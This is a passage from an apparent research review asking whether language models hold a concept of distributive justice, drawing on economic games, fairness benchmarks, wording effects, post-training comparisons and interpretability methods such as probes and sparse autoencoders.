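Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times and discarded invalid answers. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept.

| | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
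|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

A proposer who cares only about money, and expects the same of the responder, offers almost nothing, because the responder gains more by accepting even a cent than by refusing. GPT-5 mini comes close to this, while Mistral and the small Llama model give most of the money away. The large Llama model's average offer is closest to the human average, but only because its very generous and very low offers cancel out. In one of the paper's regressions, the large Llama model offers about 92% of a $10 pot when it plays for itself against another AI and 20% when it advises a person instead.

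Four of the models offered a smaller percentage as the pot grew, Gemma offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed. On most views of justice, a bigger pot is no reason to change the percentages. Whether the opponent is a person or an AI might be a reason, since only a person can spend the money. DeepSeek offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered AIs, but Gemma offered people 24 points less.

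The models also used the fairness terms that the prompts had left out. They had to write a reason before the amount, and Araujo and Uhlig found that these reasons mostly mentioned fairness as a way to avoid a refusal. Many models still used the language of fairness when they proposed unequal splits. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, and called this a "fair proposition", although the division met no recognisable standard of fairness.

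A selfish proposer may also offer half. Suppose that half of all responders would refuse $3 out of $10, and that nobody would refuse $5. An offer of $3 then earns the proposer $3.50 on average ($7 half the time), while an offer of $5 always earns $5. An equal offer is therefore weak evidence that the proposer cares about fairness. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that two versions of GPT-4o both proposed equal splits, although one had extra training to maximise its own payoff and the other to act morally.

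### Offers that the other side has to accept

In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse the split, so the player dividing the money has no refusal to fear. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the game's instructions and ran each one ten times on eight models, for up to 100 answers per model in each setting. They also varied the amount, the unit (including litres of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

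Most of the models typically split the money in half, so they gave away nearly twice as much as people do. When they departed from half, they usually gave more, although Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined to favour itself. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to half when the wording, amount or unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable, and it was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger fraction of larger sums, whereas people tend to give away a smaller fraction as the sum grows. Some of this variation could come from misread answers, because each model converted its own free-form answers into numbers.

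An equal split is less generous from a model than from a person. A person who gives away half of $10 in a dictator game has $5 less to spend, but a model has no use for the money and gives up nothing. If the other player is a person, it is unclear why the model keeps the other $5.

### Paying to punish an uneven split

In a third game, the model has no stake in the division itself. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, showed an observer how one player had divided 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up as many as 9 of them to reduce the divider's points to zero. The main study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, which the researchers created by giving personas to GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

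People punished more often as the division became more uneven and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rates jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high up to 20–10. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. Liu and colleagues describe the models' rule as "equal splits should not be punished; any unfairness should be punished", which is almost exactly what the rule-of-thumb account predicts.

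The rule isn't a way of making the players more equal. If the divider keeps *k* of the 30 points, the gap between the players is 2*k* − 30. Punishment takes everything from the divider and leaves the other player with 30 − *k*, so the gap becomes 30 − *k*, which is smaller only if *k* is more than 20. Punishing a 16–14 split, for example, widens the gap from 2 points to 14. An observer who cared only about equal outcomes would never pay to punish any split from 16–14 to 20–10. The models treated a slightly uneven split as an offence, which is a judgement about wrongdoing as well as about who should get what.

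Fairness vocabulary doesn't seem to have driven these choices. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained relatively more words about emotion, and relatively fewer about fairness, than people's explanations did. But the game encouraged talk of emotion, because participants had to rate their feelings before they decided. Leaving out this rating reduced punishment in both people and models.

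Not every model follows the all-or-nothing rule. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar 60-round game with five models and 54 people. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came closest to the human pattern, DeepSeek-V3 punished uneven splits largely regardless of cost, and Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished at all. The two studies' results match for DeepSeek-V3 but differ for GPT-3.5.

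### Where the even split comes from

If a model splits money evenly because it represents neither player as having a better claim, it should stop doing so when one of them does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) comes close to testing this. People and models decided how much of 30 cents to give to a person who had made either a judgement based on statistical likelihoods or an egalitarian one. In every trial, Claude gave nothing to a person who had made the statistical judgement and 15 cents to a person who had made the egalitarian one. The median human gifts were the same. GPT-4o consistently gave 15 cents to both.

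Claude therefore gave 15 cents in response to the recipient, while GPT-4o gave the same amount as something close to a fixed default. The egalitarian condition alone would not have revealed this difference. However, it is doubtful that the way someone makes judgements is relevant to what share of 30 cents they should get. Claude's response to the recipient may have expressed disapproval rather than a view about just shares.

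Memory is another possible source of equal splits, since half is the most common human offer in the ultimatum game, a result often repeated in the literature. Memory explains the dictator game less well, because a model that repeated the published average would give 28%. The tic-tac-toe experiments showed that disguising a game doesn't reliably prevent recall, but an examiner can change the payoffs so that the remembered answer becomes a bad one. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

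In Bin Tareaf's version of the ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points and a responder who refuses gets 40 instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should refuse every offer below 40. In the ordinary game, people tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf gave each model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games at each offer.

Only one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had a limit of 40. Qwen3-32B had no clear limit in the ordinary game. In the new game, where refusing guaranteed it 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf attributes this limit to memory of the human limit, but a dislike of unequal shares would produce much the same pattern. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, refusing leaves a gap of 40 points between the players. Accepting 33 leaves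 a smaller gap (67 to 33), while accepting anything below 30 leaves a larger one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points instead of the guaranteed 40. This may be a habit of agreeing, but a strict utilitarian would also accept every offer, because accepting preserves all 100 points.

The distilled DeepSeek model evidently based its choices on the payoffs it was given. This is evidence against recall from training data, but it shows attention to the model's own gain rather than to justice. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the games, and their answers didn't predict how they played.

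Post-training could also have taught models a norm of splitting evenly, since people who rate answers may prefer ones that look generous and even-handed. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B asked less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it, the reverse of what people do. The paper gives a similar account as one possible explanation, that training to be helpful suppresses self-serving valuations.

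The largest comparison of models before and after post-training tested how well they predict human play. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model without post-training and its post-trained ("aligned") counterpart. They gave each model the record of a game up to a human player's decision and computed the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They then measured how well these probabilities predicted 10,050 real decisions in multi-round games.

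The base model predicted people's behaviour better than the aligned model in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. But in games with a single round, the aligned model did better in 57 of 71. When players bargained over a sum of money, aligned models predicted the first round better, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models predicted the later rounds better, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards behaviour that people approve of, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop as a game goes on.

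This makes it more likely that post-training instils a norm, but it doesn't show that the norm is an even split. In the single-round games, aligned models moved towards the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. The study also had no dictator game, and a model can predict what people will do without doing the same itself. A more direct test would give the base and aligned models in each pair the same dictator prompt and compare how much probability they assign to giving half. If the base models already favoured half, post-training could not be the main source of that preference.

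Even if a model learned to split evenly in post-training, it could still have a concept of distributive justice. Children also learn to share evenly from adults who praise them for it, and many later understand when an even split would be wrong. The relevant test is whether the model still splits evenly when one side has a stronger claim.

### When one word changes what people give

People divide money differently depending on the wording, even when the payoffs stay the same, so a similar change in a model's gifts does not by itself show that the model has no view about shares. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, gave 567 people an all-or-nothing dictator game, in which either they or another participant would get $0.50. The instructions differed only in the verb used for the choice. Some people chose between "steal" and "don't steal", for example, and others between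 "boost" and "don't boost". The other verbs were "take", "demand", "give" and "donate".

When the wording included "steal", 29.5% of people let the other participant have the money, compared with 5.0% when it included "boost". Most differences among the other words were too small to be reliable, and several earlier studies had failed to replicate a difference between "give" and "take". Another 221 people rated how right or wrong each action sounded. More people had given the money away when the ratings of the two options were further apart.

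Capraro and Vanzo cite a similar effect in an ultimatum experiment, where responders refused less often when the instructions described refusal as "payoff reduction" than as "costly punishment". *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) reports that recipients who could choose the wording of a dictator game tended to choose words likely to earn them more. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, argue that behavioural economics is moving towards theories in which people's preferences depend on how the options are described as well as on their payoffs.

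The word "steal" implies that the money already belongs to the other person, which is a reason to give that person more of it. People who gave more when they read "steal" may have been responding to this implied claim as well as to the word's tone, even though the instructions assigned the money to nobody. "BTC" and "Bitcoin", by contrast, have the same implications for who should get what.

Sensitivity to wording is therefore evidence against a concept mainly when the change has no bearing on anyone's claim. The order of the options, for example, made no significant difference to the people in Capraro and Vanzo's study. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, swapping the order of two actions cut Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Such large effects were uncommon, though. Presenting the same information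 in another form significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changing what the models were told, or settings such as group size, did so in 56 of 111.

The effects of translation are harder to interpret. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models playing the ultimatum game reached agreement 92% of the time in English and 69% in Punjabi, although average opening offers were nearly the same (43 and 41). A player's claim to the money doesn't depend on the language of the game, but the models may understand Punjabi less well. Researchers would need to check comprehension before drawing any conclusion about justice.

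The strongest evidence against a concept of distributive justice would be a model whose gifts change with irrelevant wording but not with relevant reasons. Suppose a model gives away half of the money it finds in the street, but nearly all of it when it saw the money fall from the other player's pocket. If neutral rewordings change these gifts by only a few percentage points, the model is responding to the other player's prior claim, with some noise. If instead calling the money "BTC" changes the gifts by 30 points, and seeing who dropped the money makes no difference, a concept of just shares is a poor explanation of what the model gives.

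Experiments that use loaded words like "steal" should include another version in which the instructions state that the money belongs to nobody. If the word affects the split by implying that someone already has a claim to the money, its effect should shrink in this version. If the effect comes only from association with the word, it would probably remain. People should also take this test, since their response to "steal" might persist too.

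## Whether models respond to need, effort and luck

If a model has a concept of distributive justice, its answers should change when a distributive reason such as need changes, and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail does. This is a stronger test than asking a model to divide goods by stated values or split $100 with a stranger, because a simple habit can't pass both parts. A model that always splits evenly will ignore a household's broken heating as well as the colour of its front door, while a model that reacts to every detail will respond to both. Near-equal giving in money games can't settle the question, because neither player had worked for the money or needed it more.

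### What people do with luck and merit

Economists study people's views of effort and luck with "spectator" experiments, in which someone with nothing at stake divides other people's earnings. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden paired online workers who had done the same task. One worker in each pair was initially due $6 and the other nothing. Each of 1,000 American and 1,000 Norwegian spectators decided how much of one pair's money to move from one worker to the other, and the workers received the resulting amounts.

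In the first of three versions, chance determined who was due the $6. In the second, the more productive worker got it. In the third, chance decided again, but moving money reduced the total. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran a similar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University and compared the students with the American spectators.

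Both studies measure the outcome with the Gini coefficient, which for two workers is the gap between their incomes divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if one worker keeps everything. The table also gives the average gap in dollars when moving money was free.

| | Earnings from luck | Earnings from performance |
|---|---|---|
| American public | 0.36 ($2.16) | 0.56 ($3.36) |
| MBA students | 0.43 ($2.58) | 0.62 ($3.72) |

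Both groups accepted more inequality when it came from performance, by about 0.2 on the Gini scale. Making redistribution costly had a negligible effect on the general public in the United States and Norway, but among the MBA students, a rule that gave the loser only 50 cents for every dollar taken from the winner raised the Gini coefficient by 0.20.

People also disagree about whether luck and merit justify unequal pay. Almås and colleagues estimate that 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians are meritocrats, who think unequal pay is fair if it comes from productivity and unfair if it comes from luck. Egalitarians reject both kinds of inequality, and libertarians accept both. Americans were more often libertarian and Norwegians more often egalitarian, and the average Gini coefficient across the three versions of the experiment was 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. Many of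 the MBA students fitted none of these views, because they took more from a lucky winner than from a productive one but still let the lucky winner keep the larger share.

*Fairness Across the World*, a study of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, found that people's acceptance of an inequality depends much more on its source than on the cost of redistribution. Countries disagreed mainly about luck, so there is no single human answer for a model to match. According to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance.

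A limited search found no study that gave a language model this luck-and-merit task, so it is unknown how models would divide the $6. The task would be easy to adapt, because the instructions need no fairness vocabulary. They only have to state that a coin toss decided who was due the money, or that one worker completed more of the task. Different views and habits would lead to different divisions, shown here as dollars for the initial winner and loser:

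| | Luck | Performance | Luck, with half of any transfer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, or a habit of equalising | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Strict meritocrat | 3 and 3 | 6 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Libertarian, or a habit of changing nothing | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Maximiser of the total | any division | any division | 6 and 0 |

The third version would help identify the welfare maximizers that Hosseini and Khanna describe, since they should stop redistributing once doing so wastes money. But a model that ignores the source of the earnings could hold egalitarian or libertarian views, or none. Adding need would help distinguish these cases. If the loser can't afford her medicine, an egalitarian has a reason to give her more than half, while a habit of equalising would still produce $3 each. The examiner should also replace the coin toss with a die roll, which shouldn't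 affect how the model divides the money.

A model could still reproduce the human pattern from memory, because economists have published so much about it. Testing with new kinds of work and new sources of luck would reduce that risk, as new problem structures do for the need–taste pair.

### Treating everyone alike

Some fairness tests ask models when to treat groups of people differently. Models have done badly on these tests, and researchers have usually concluded that models can't recognise relevant differences between groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can recognise them but often treat both groups alike because that is easier than judging whether a difference matters in the given case and what follows from it. Psychologists call replacing a hard judgement with an easier one heuristic substitution, and have long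 studied it in people.

The researchers used four sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Under the answer key, half the questions in each set call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. One set covers support for careers. A sample question is whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black Americans or White Americans among postsecondary teachers, or whether neither group needs one. The correct answer in the key is Black Americans, who are underrepresented in that job. For sewing machine operators, where the numbers are more balanced, the correct answer is that no effort is needed. The other sets cover which assumption about a person is more harmful, which of two phrases is more harmful, and who should avoid using something from another culture.

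The proposed remedy has two stages. In the first, the prompt quotes John Rawls's two principles of justice and asks whether group membership is relevant to the question. The model must answer "liberty" if the groups should be treated alike and "difference" if they shouldn't. In the second, the model answers the original question with that label included in the prompt. The researchers compared this method with direct questions, requests to remove bias, the two principles without the labeling stage, and two worked examples.

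The two-stage method gave the best score on the questions that call for different treatment in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But that score ignores the questions where both groups should be treated alike. Averaging the published scores of the ten models gives a less favourable picture:

| Question set | Correct when groups should be treated differently: direct → two-stage | Correct on all questions: direct → two-stage |
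|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% → 52% | 29% → 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% → 53% | 60% → 72% |
| Career support | 57% → 85% | 55% → 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% → 54% | 65% → 64% |

The career questions are the closest to distributive justice, and the method didn't improve overall accuracy on them. Accuracy rose 28 points on one half of the questions and fell 28 points on the other. The models had mostly become more likely to favour a group, whether or not that was correct under the answer key.

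GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, provides the strongest support for the substitution hypothesis. When asked directly, it chose the right group in only 12% of the career questions that called for different treatment, but it was right on nearly all those that called for equal treatment. With two stages, it scored 79% on the first kind and 63% on the second, and its overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Qwen2.5 7B doesn't fit the hypothesis on this set. When asked directly, it already favoured the right group in 87% of the questions that called for different treatment, and it recommended equal treatment in only about 15% of the questions that called for it.

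In the first stage, eight of the ten models answered "difference" to more than 96% of the career questions, although this was right for only half. Supplying the correct labels raised average accuracy on the career questions to 77%, and supplying reversed labels lowered it to 38%. So the models could use the distinction when it was given to them, but most could not draw it themselves. They may have lacked information about how many Black Americans work in each job, which would be a gap in their knowledge of employment rather than of justice.

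On the harmful-assumption questions, accuracy was 41% with correct labels and 39% with reversed ones, so the improvement on those questions can't have come mainly from recognising which differences were relevant.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence of the hypothesis inside seven open models. They gave each model the same career question, labeled first "liberty" and then "difference", and recorded which neurons, the small computing units within each layer, responded most to the switch. They then turned off the 100 neurons in each layer most closely associated with the correct label. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points on questions that called for different treatment, and by 20 points on those that called for equal treatment. Turning off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy by about one point or less.

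The selected neurons affected the answers. But the two runs differed by only one word, so the neurons may have carried information about that word without representing a principle of justice. Repeating the removal with the labels "X" and "Y", or with a description of the facts instead of a label, would help rule this out.

The evidence that models favour equal treatment by default is weaker. When no label was given, the neurons linked to equal treatment were more active than the others for over 70% of questions in six of the seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, this held for 1,963 of 2,000 questions. But when asked the career questions directly, that model recommended equal treatment in only about 40% of the cases that called for it. If the activity measurements also came from the career questions, as the removal results did, they predict the model's answers poorly.

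The study doesn't test scenarios stripped of fairness cues. The two-stage prompt names the principles, and although the direct questions don't, those about careers still ask what "should" be done for named racial groups. The two-stage prompt also uses Rawls loosely, since his first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties, which isn't the same as ignoring group membership when offering career services.

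The answer key is open to dispute. Someone who follows Nozick could object to favouring any group in a career programme, however unequal the numbers, and a luck egalitarian would want to know why the numbers differ. Both may understand the distinction well and still be marked wrong on half the questions. A better test would describe two applicants, vary what each had to overcome, and accept any answers that consistently followed a recognisable view of justice.

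### Total return and inequality

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models distribute tasks among recipients who produced different returns on the same investment. Giving more tasks to the more productive recipients raised the total return but also increased inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Most models strongly favoured total return over equality by default. A model's rank on popular leaderboards of general ability didn't predict how well it handled this trade-off.

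This fits the experiments on indivisible goods, in which models also tended towards the highest total. The even splits in money games don't contradict it, because the total is $100 however the players divide it. A model could therefore be combining two simple rules, giving more to whoever produces more and splitting evenly when everyone produces the same.

A model that gives more to productive recipients could be maximising returns or rewarding contribution. The Social Welfare Function benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because giving more to productive recipients serves both aims. The spectator experiments separate them by keeping the money the same and changing how the winner got it. A better test of whether models respond to effort would compare recipients who were equally productive but had worked different hours.

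Shi and colleagues also found that common persuasion strategies easily changed the models' allocations. This matters most when the persuasion adds no new facts about the recipients. A person with a settled view of justice may change an allocation after learning that one recipient is ill, but shouldn't change it just because someone insists.

### Finding the facts that matter

A reason such as need or effort can't affect how a model divides something if the model never picks it out. Most tests describe little besides the relevant reason, so the model doesn't have to find it. Kilov and colleagues examined this problem in 2025 with two experiments, each using 12 moral scenarios and the same six models. Models and people listed the relevant features of each scenario, weighted them and explained their importance. Other people then compared pairs of answers without being told to look for any particular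 conclusion.

The first experiment used published scenarios, and none of the models did worse than ordinary people on any measure. For the second, the researchers used unpublished scenarios, removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, scoring −0.35 on a log-odds scale. This is a modest deficit, meaning that judges would prefer its list of features to the human one about 41% of the time.

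The scenarios both removed loaded words such as "steal" and added clutter, so it is unclear which change hurt the models. This matters crucially for fairness vocabulary, because if removing the words caused the drop, the models had been using them to find the relevant facts. If the clutter caused it, the models had a problem with attention. Testing four versions of each scenario, with and without the loaded words and with and without the clutter, would separate the two effects.

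The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best human response to each scenario but used each model's first response. Professional philosophers did no better than other people. The models tested are now old, and the scenarios were everyday dilemmas between people, so they don't show how well models find the facts that matter when deciding what share each person should get.

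Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that pessimistic results like these underestimate models. Lazar also co-wrote the 2025 study. They mainly criticize MoReBench, which scores a model's analysis of a dilemma against a checklist written by philosophers. Strong models usually satisfy only 60–75% of the checklist. Zhu and Lazar object that a good analysis needn't mention every item, and that the philosophers had a different task from the models, since they wrote checklists instead of essays.

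Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. The checklists from three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68–72% for the same models' ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the test's instructions allowed. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria in more general terms and another model checked them, the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

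Zhu and Lazar argue convincingly that the original scores were too low, but it is less clear that the new scores measure moral understanding. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, wrote checklists that covered 81% of the philosophers' points, and after the rewriting Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as GPT-5.4. Many dilemmas call for the same general considerations, so a list that mentions need, effort, earlier promises and effects on other people would cover much of what matters in almost any dispute over shares. It is harder to notice that the promise was made to someone else, or that the need has already been met. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good checklists and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

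### Changes that should make no difference

The other half of the test, in which only irrelevant details change, needs no answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 scenarios. The researchers added irrelevant details to the scenarios, or put an emotional story or an unrelated conversation before them, and asked the models to list the morally relevant features each time.

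A separate program turned each feature into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how closely the features listed with the distractions matched those listed without them. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas feature lists for unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much weaker model, included to check the measure, scored close to the level for unrelated scenarios in several conditions. The distractions often changed how many features the eight main models listed, but the content stayed broadly similar.

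This is more encouraging than the 2025 result, but the measure could miss a failure that matters for a just division. Suppose a model lists eight features of a scenario. With distractions added, seven of them still have close matches at 0.86, but the model omits the broken heating, whose nearest match scores only 0.61. The average is (7 × 0.86 + 0.61)/8, or about 0.83, well within the range the researchers count as stable. A model that gave the same generic list for every scenario would score even higher, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Models were also asked only to list features, so a model could list the heating every time and still divide the blankets evenly.

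Judgements about who deserves what are less stable. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They wrote 26 other versions of each, changing who the sentence was about but keeping the reason. Nine models labelled every version "fair" or "unfair".

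The models' answers varied with pronouns and gender, which don't affect whether hard work earns a raise. The models were more likely to choose "fair" for sentences about "he", "she" or "they" than for those about "you", by 36 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B. Most models also chose "fair" more often for sentences about a non-binary person than for the same sentences about a man, by 10 points for GPT-4o Mini and 30 for Llama 3.1 8B.

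The same experiment also tested sensitivity to reasons, because half the sentences gave a bad reason, such as "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible". Grok 4 Fast Reasoning labelled 76% of the sentences correctly and the other models 53–69%, where guessing would give 50%. So the reasons had some effect, but for several models a change of pronoun or gender had a large effect too. The prompt asked for a "fair" or "unfair" label and the sentences often contained "deserve", so these results don't show what the models would do without fairness vocabulary. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and inclusion, which may have led the models to associate them with fairness. The word-association account would predict this, but the study didn't test the explanation.

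Dividing goods often means weighing one reason against another, such as one person's need against another's work. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested whether models weigh moral values consistently. The study gave five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or protection from physical harm. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking of the principles can explain its choices.

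Each model judged 12 sets of wrongs, and 36 of the resulting 60 sets of choices each fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. If a coin flip decided each of the 21 pairs of principles, a set of choices would fit some ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But only eight sets followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

The rankings also depended on which of the two wrongs the prompt presented first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok went from treating physical harm as the worst violation to treating it as the second least serious. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence, a preference for whichever wrong comes first could create a consistent ranking by itself. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so they might be more consistent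 when they can reason first. Some variation between sets is also reasonable, because a severe betrayal can be worse than a mild injury.

Averaging hid most of this instability. When Wasson and colleagues combined all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models produced clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of these models, the combined ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. Similarly, in a spectator experiment, a model might take more from lucky winners than from productive ones on average, but do the opposite whenever the prompt named the loser first. Researchers running that experiment on models should therefore report the difference between the luck and performance conditions separately for each wording and name order.

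## Reading fairness from a model's hidden states

A model may represent which person is in need even if its answers change with the order of the names, and steady answers don't prove that it does. To check, researchers examine the hidden states from which the model computes its answers. Several 2026 studies looked for fairness and other moral ideas in these states and reached conflicting conclusions.

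### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from a hidden state. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model represents which of two farmers, Ana or Ben, has the drier field. She runs the model on several hundred scenarios and saves the hidden state at the same point in each one, as a list of d numbers, h₁ to h_d. She labels the scenario 1 if Ana's field is drier and 0 if Ben's is. The probe computes

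score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and predicts "Ana" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, while the model itself stays the same. The examiner then counts how often the probe is right on scenarios that were not in its training set.

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along it, the more confidently the probe predicts "Ana". Researchers compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

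A probe's high accuracy means that the hidden states differ in some way that matches the labels, but that difference may not be the one the researcher meant to detect. Texts about injustice often contain words like "cheated" and "unfair" and are often about exams, wages or queues, so a probe can succeed by detecting the words or the topic.

Matched neutral texts remove some of these shortcuts. If every sentence about cheating in an exam is paired with one of the same length and structure about an ordinary exam, the topic no longer predicts the label. But the paired sentences have to differ in a few words, and those words still predict it. Researchers can control for those words with held-out wording, training the probe on one vocabulary and testing it on another.

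Retraining a probe on shuffled labels guards against a different mistake. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 sentences each. With so many more parameters than sentences, a probe can fit almost any labels on its training sentences, even random ones. After retraining on shuffled labels, its accuracy on new texts should fall to chance. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test, such as near-copies of one scenario in both the training and test sets.

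### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the property that the examiner chose to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate small network that developers train to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large stock of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + c.

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and c is a constant. In a common design, the autoencoder computes all the activations from h, sets all but the largest few to zero, and adds up the directions weighted by their activations. Training reduces the difference between this sum and h. One autoencoder for a Llama model with a billion parameters has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Because so few can be active together, individual features often specialise in a recognisable subject.

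Researchers work out what a feature responds to after training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran 50,000 web documents through their models, collected the passages that activated each feature most, and had GPT-5.1 describe them. People then checked the descriptions. The procedure is sensible but leaves the same ambiguity as a probe. A feature that is most active on passages about unequal pay may respond to the inequality, to pay in general or to the word "unfair".

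### Separate directions that share something

Both studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which psychologists including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed. It divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty.

Yu and colleagues studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them with post-training and half without. To find a fairness direction, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of many short scenarios about fairness and subtracted the average for a contrast set:

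v = average(fairness scenarios) − average(contrast scenarios).

The contrast set contained scenarios about the other foundations or breaches of social convention. The convention scenarios are a stricter control than neutral text because, like the fairness scenarios, they describe someone breaking a norm.

Yu and colleagues then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction. People had labelled the posts by foundation, but the models received only the text. They report that the foundations form clearly separable directions that match the human labels. They also report that this pattern emerges in pretraining and that post-training changes parts of it. Steering the models by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv, shifted their moral judgements in predictable ways, as did adding only the sparse autoencoder features that best matched the direction.

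The Reddit test shows that the directions don't depend on the format of the original scenarios. It is weaker evidence that they don't depend on wording, since people who complain about unfairness on Reddit often call it unfair. Steering shows that a direction can influence the answers, but a direction that represented only the word "unfair" might influence them too.

Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six moral foundations on three small open models. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and filtered by automatic checks. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. However, the test sets were small, and a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. In the smallest model, accuracy was at least 87.5% even in the first layers. Hidden states in those layers combine little information from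 across the sentence, so the probes may have relied mostly on vocabulary.

The angles between the six directions are more informative. If the model only detected that a text was moral, the directions would nearly coincide. The average cosine between them was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so they are distinct but share a component. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes in the same way for non-moral properties (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). The average cosine between those directions was 0.013, which corresponds to almost exactly a right angle.

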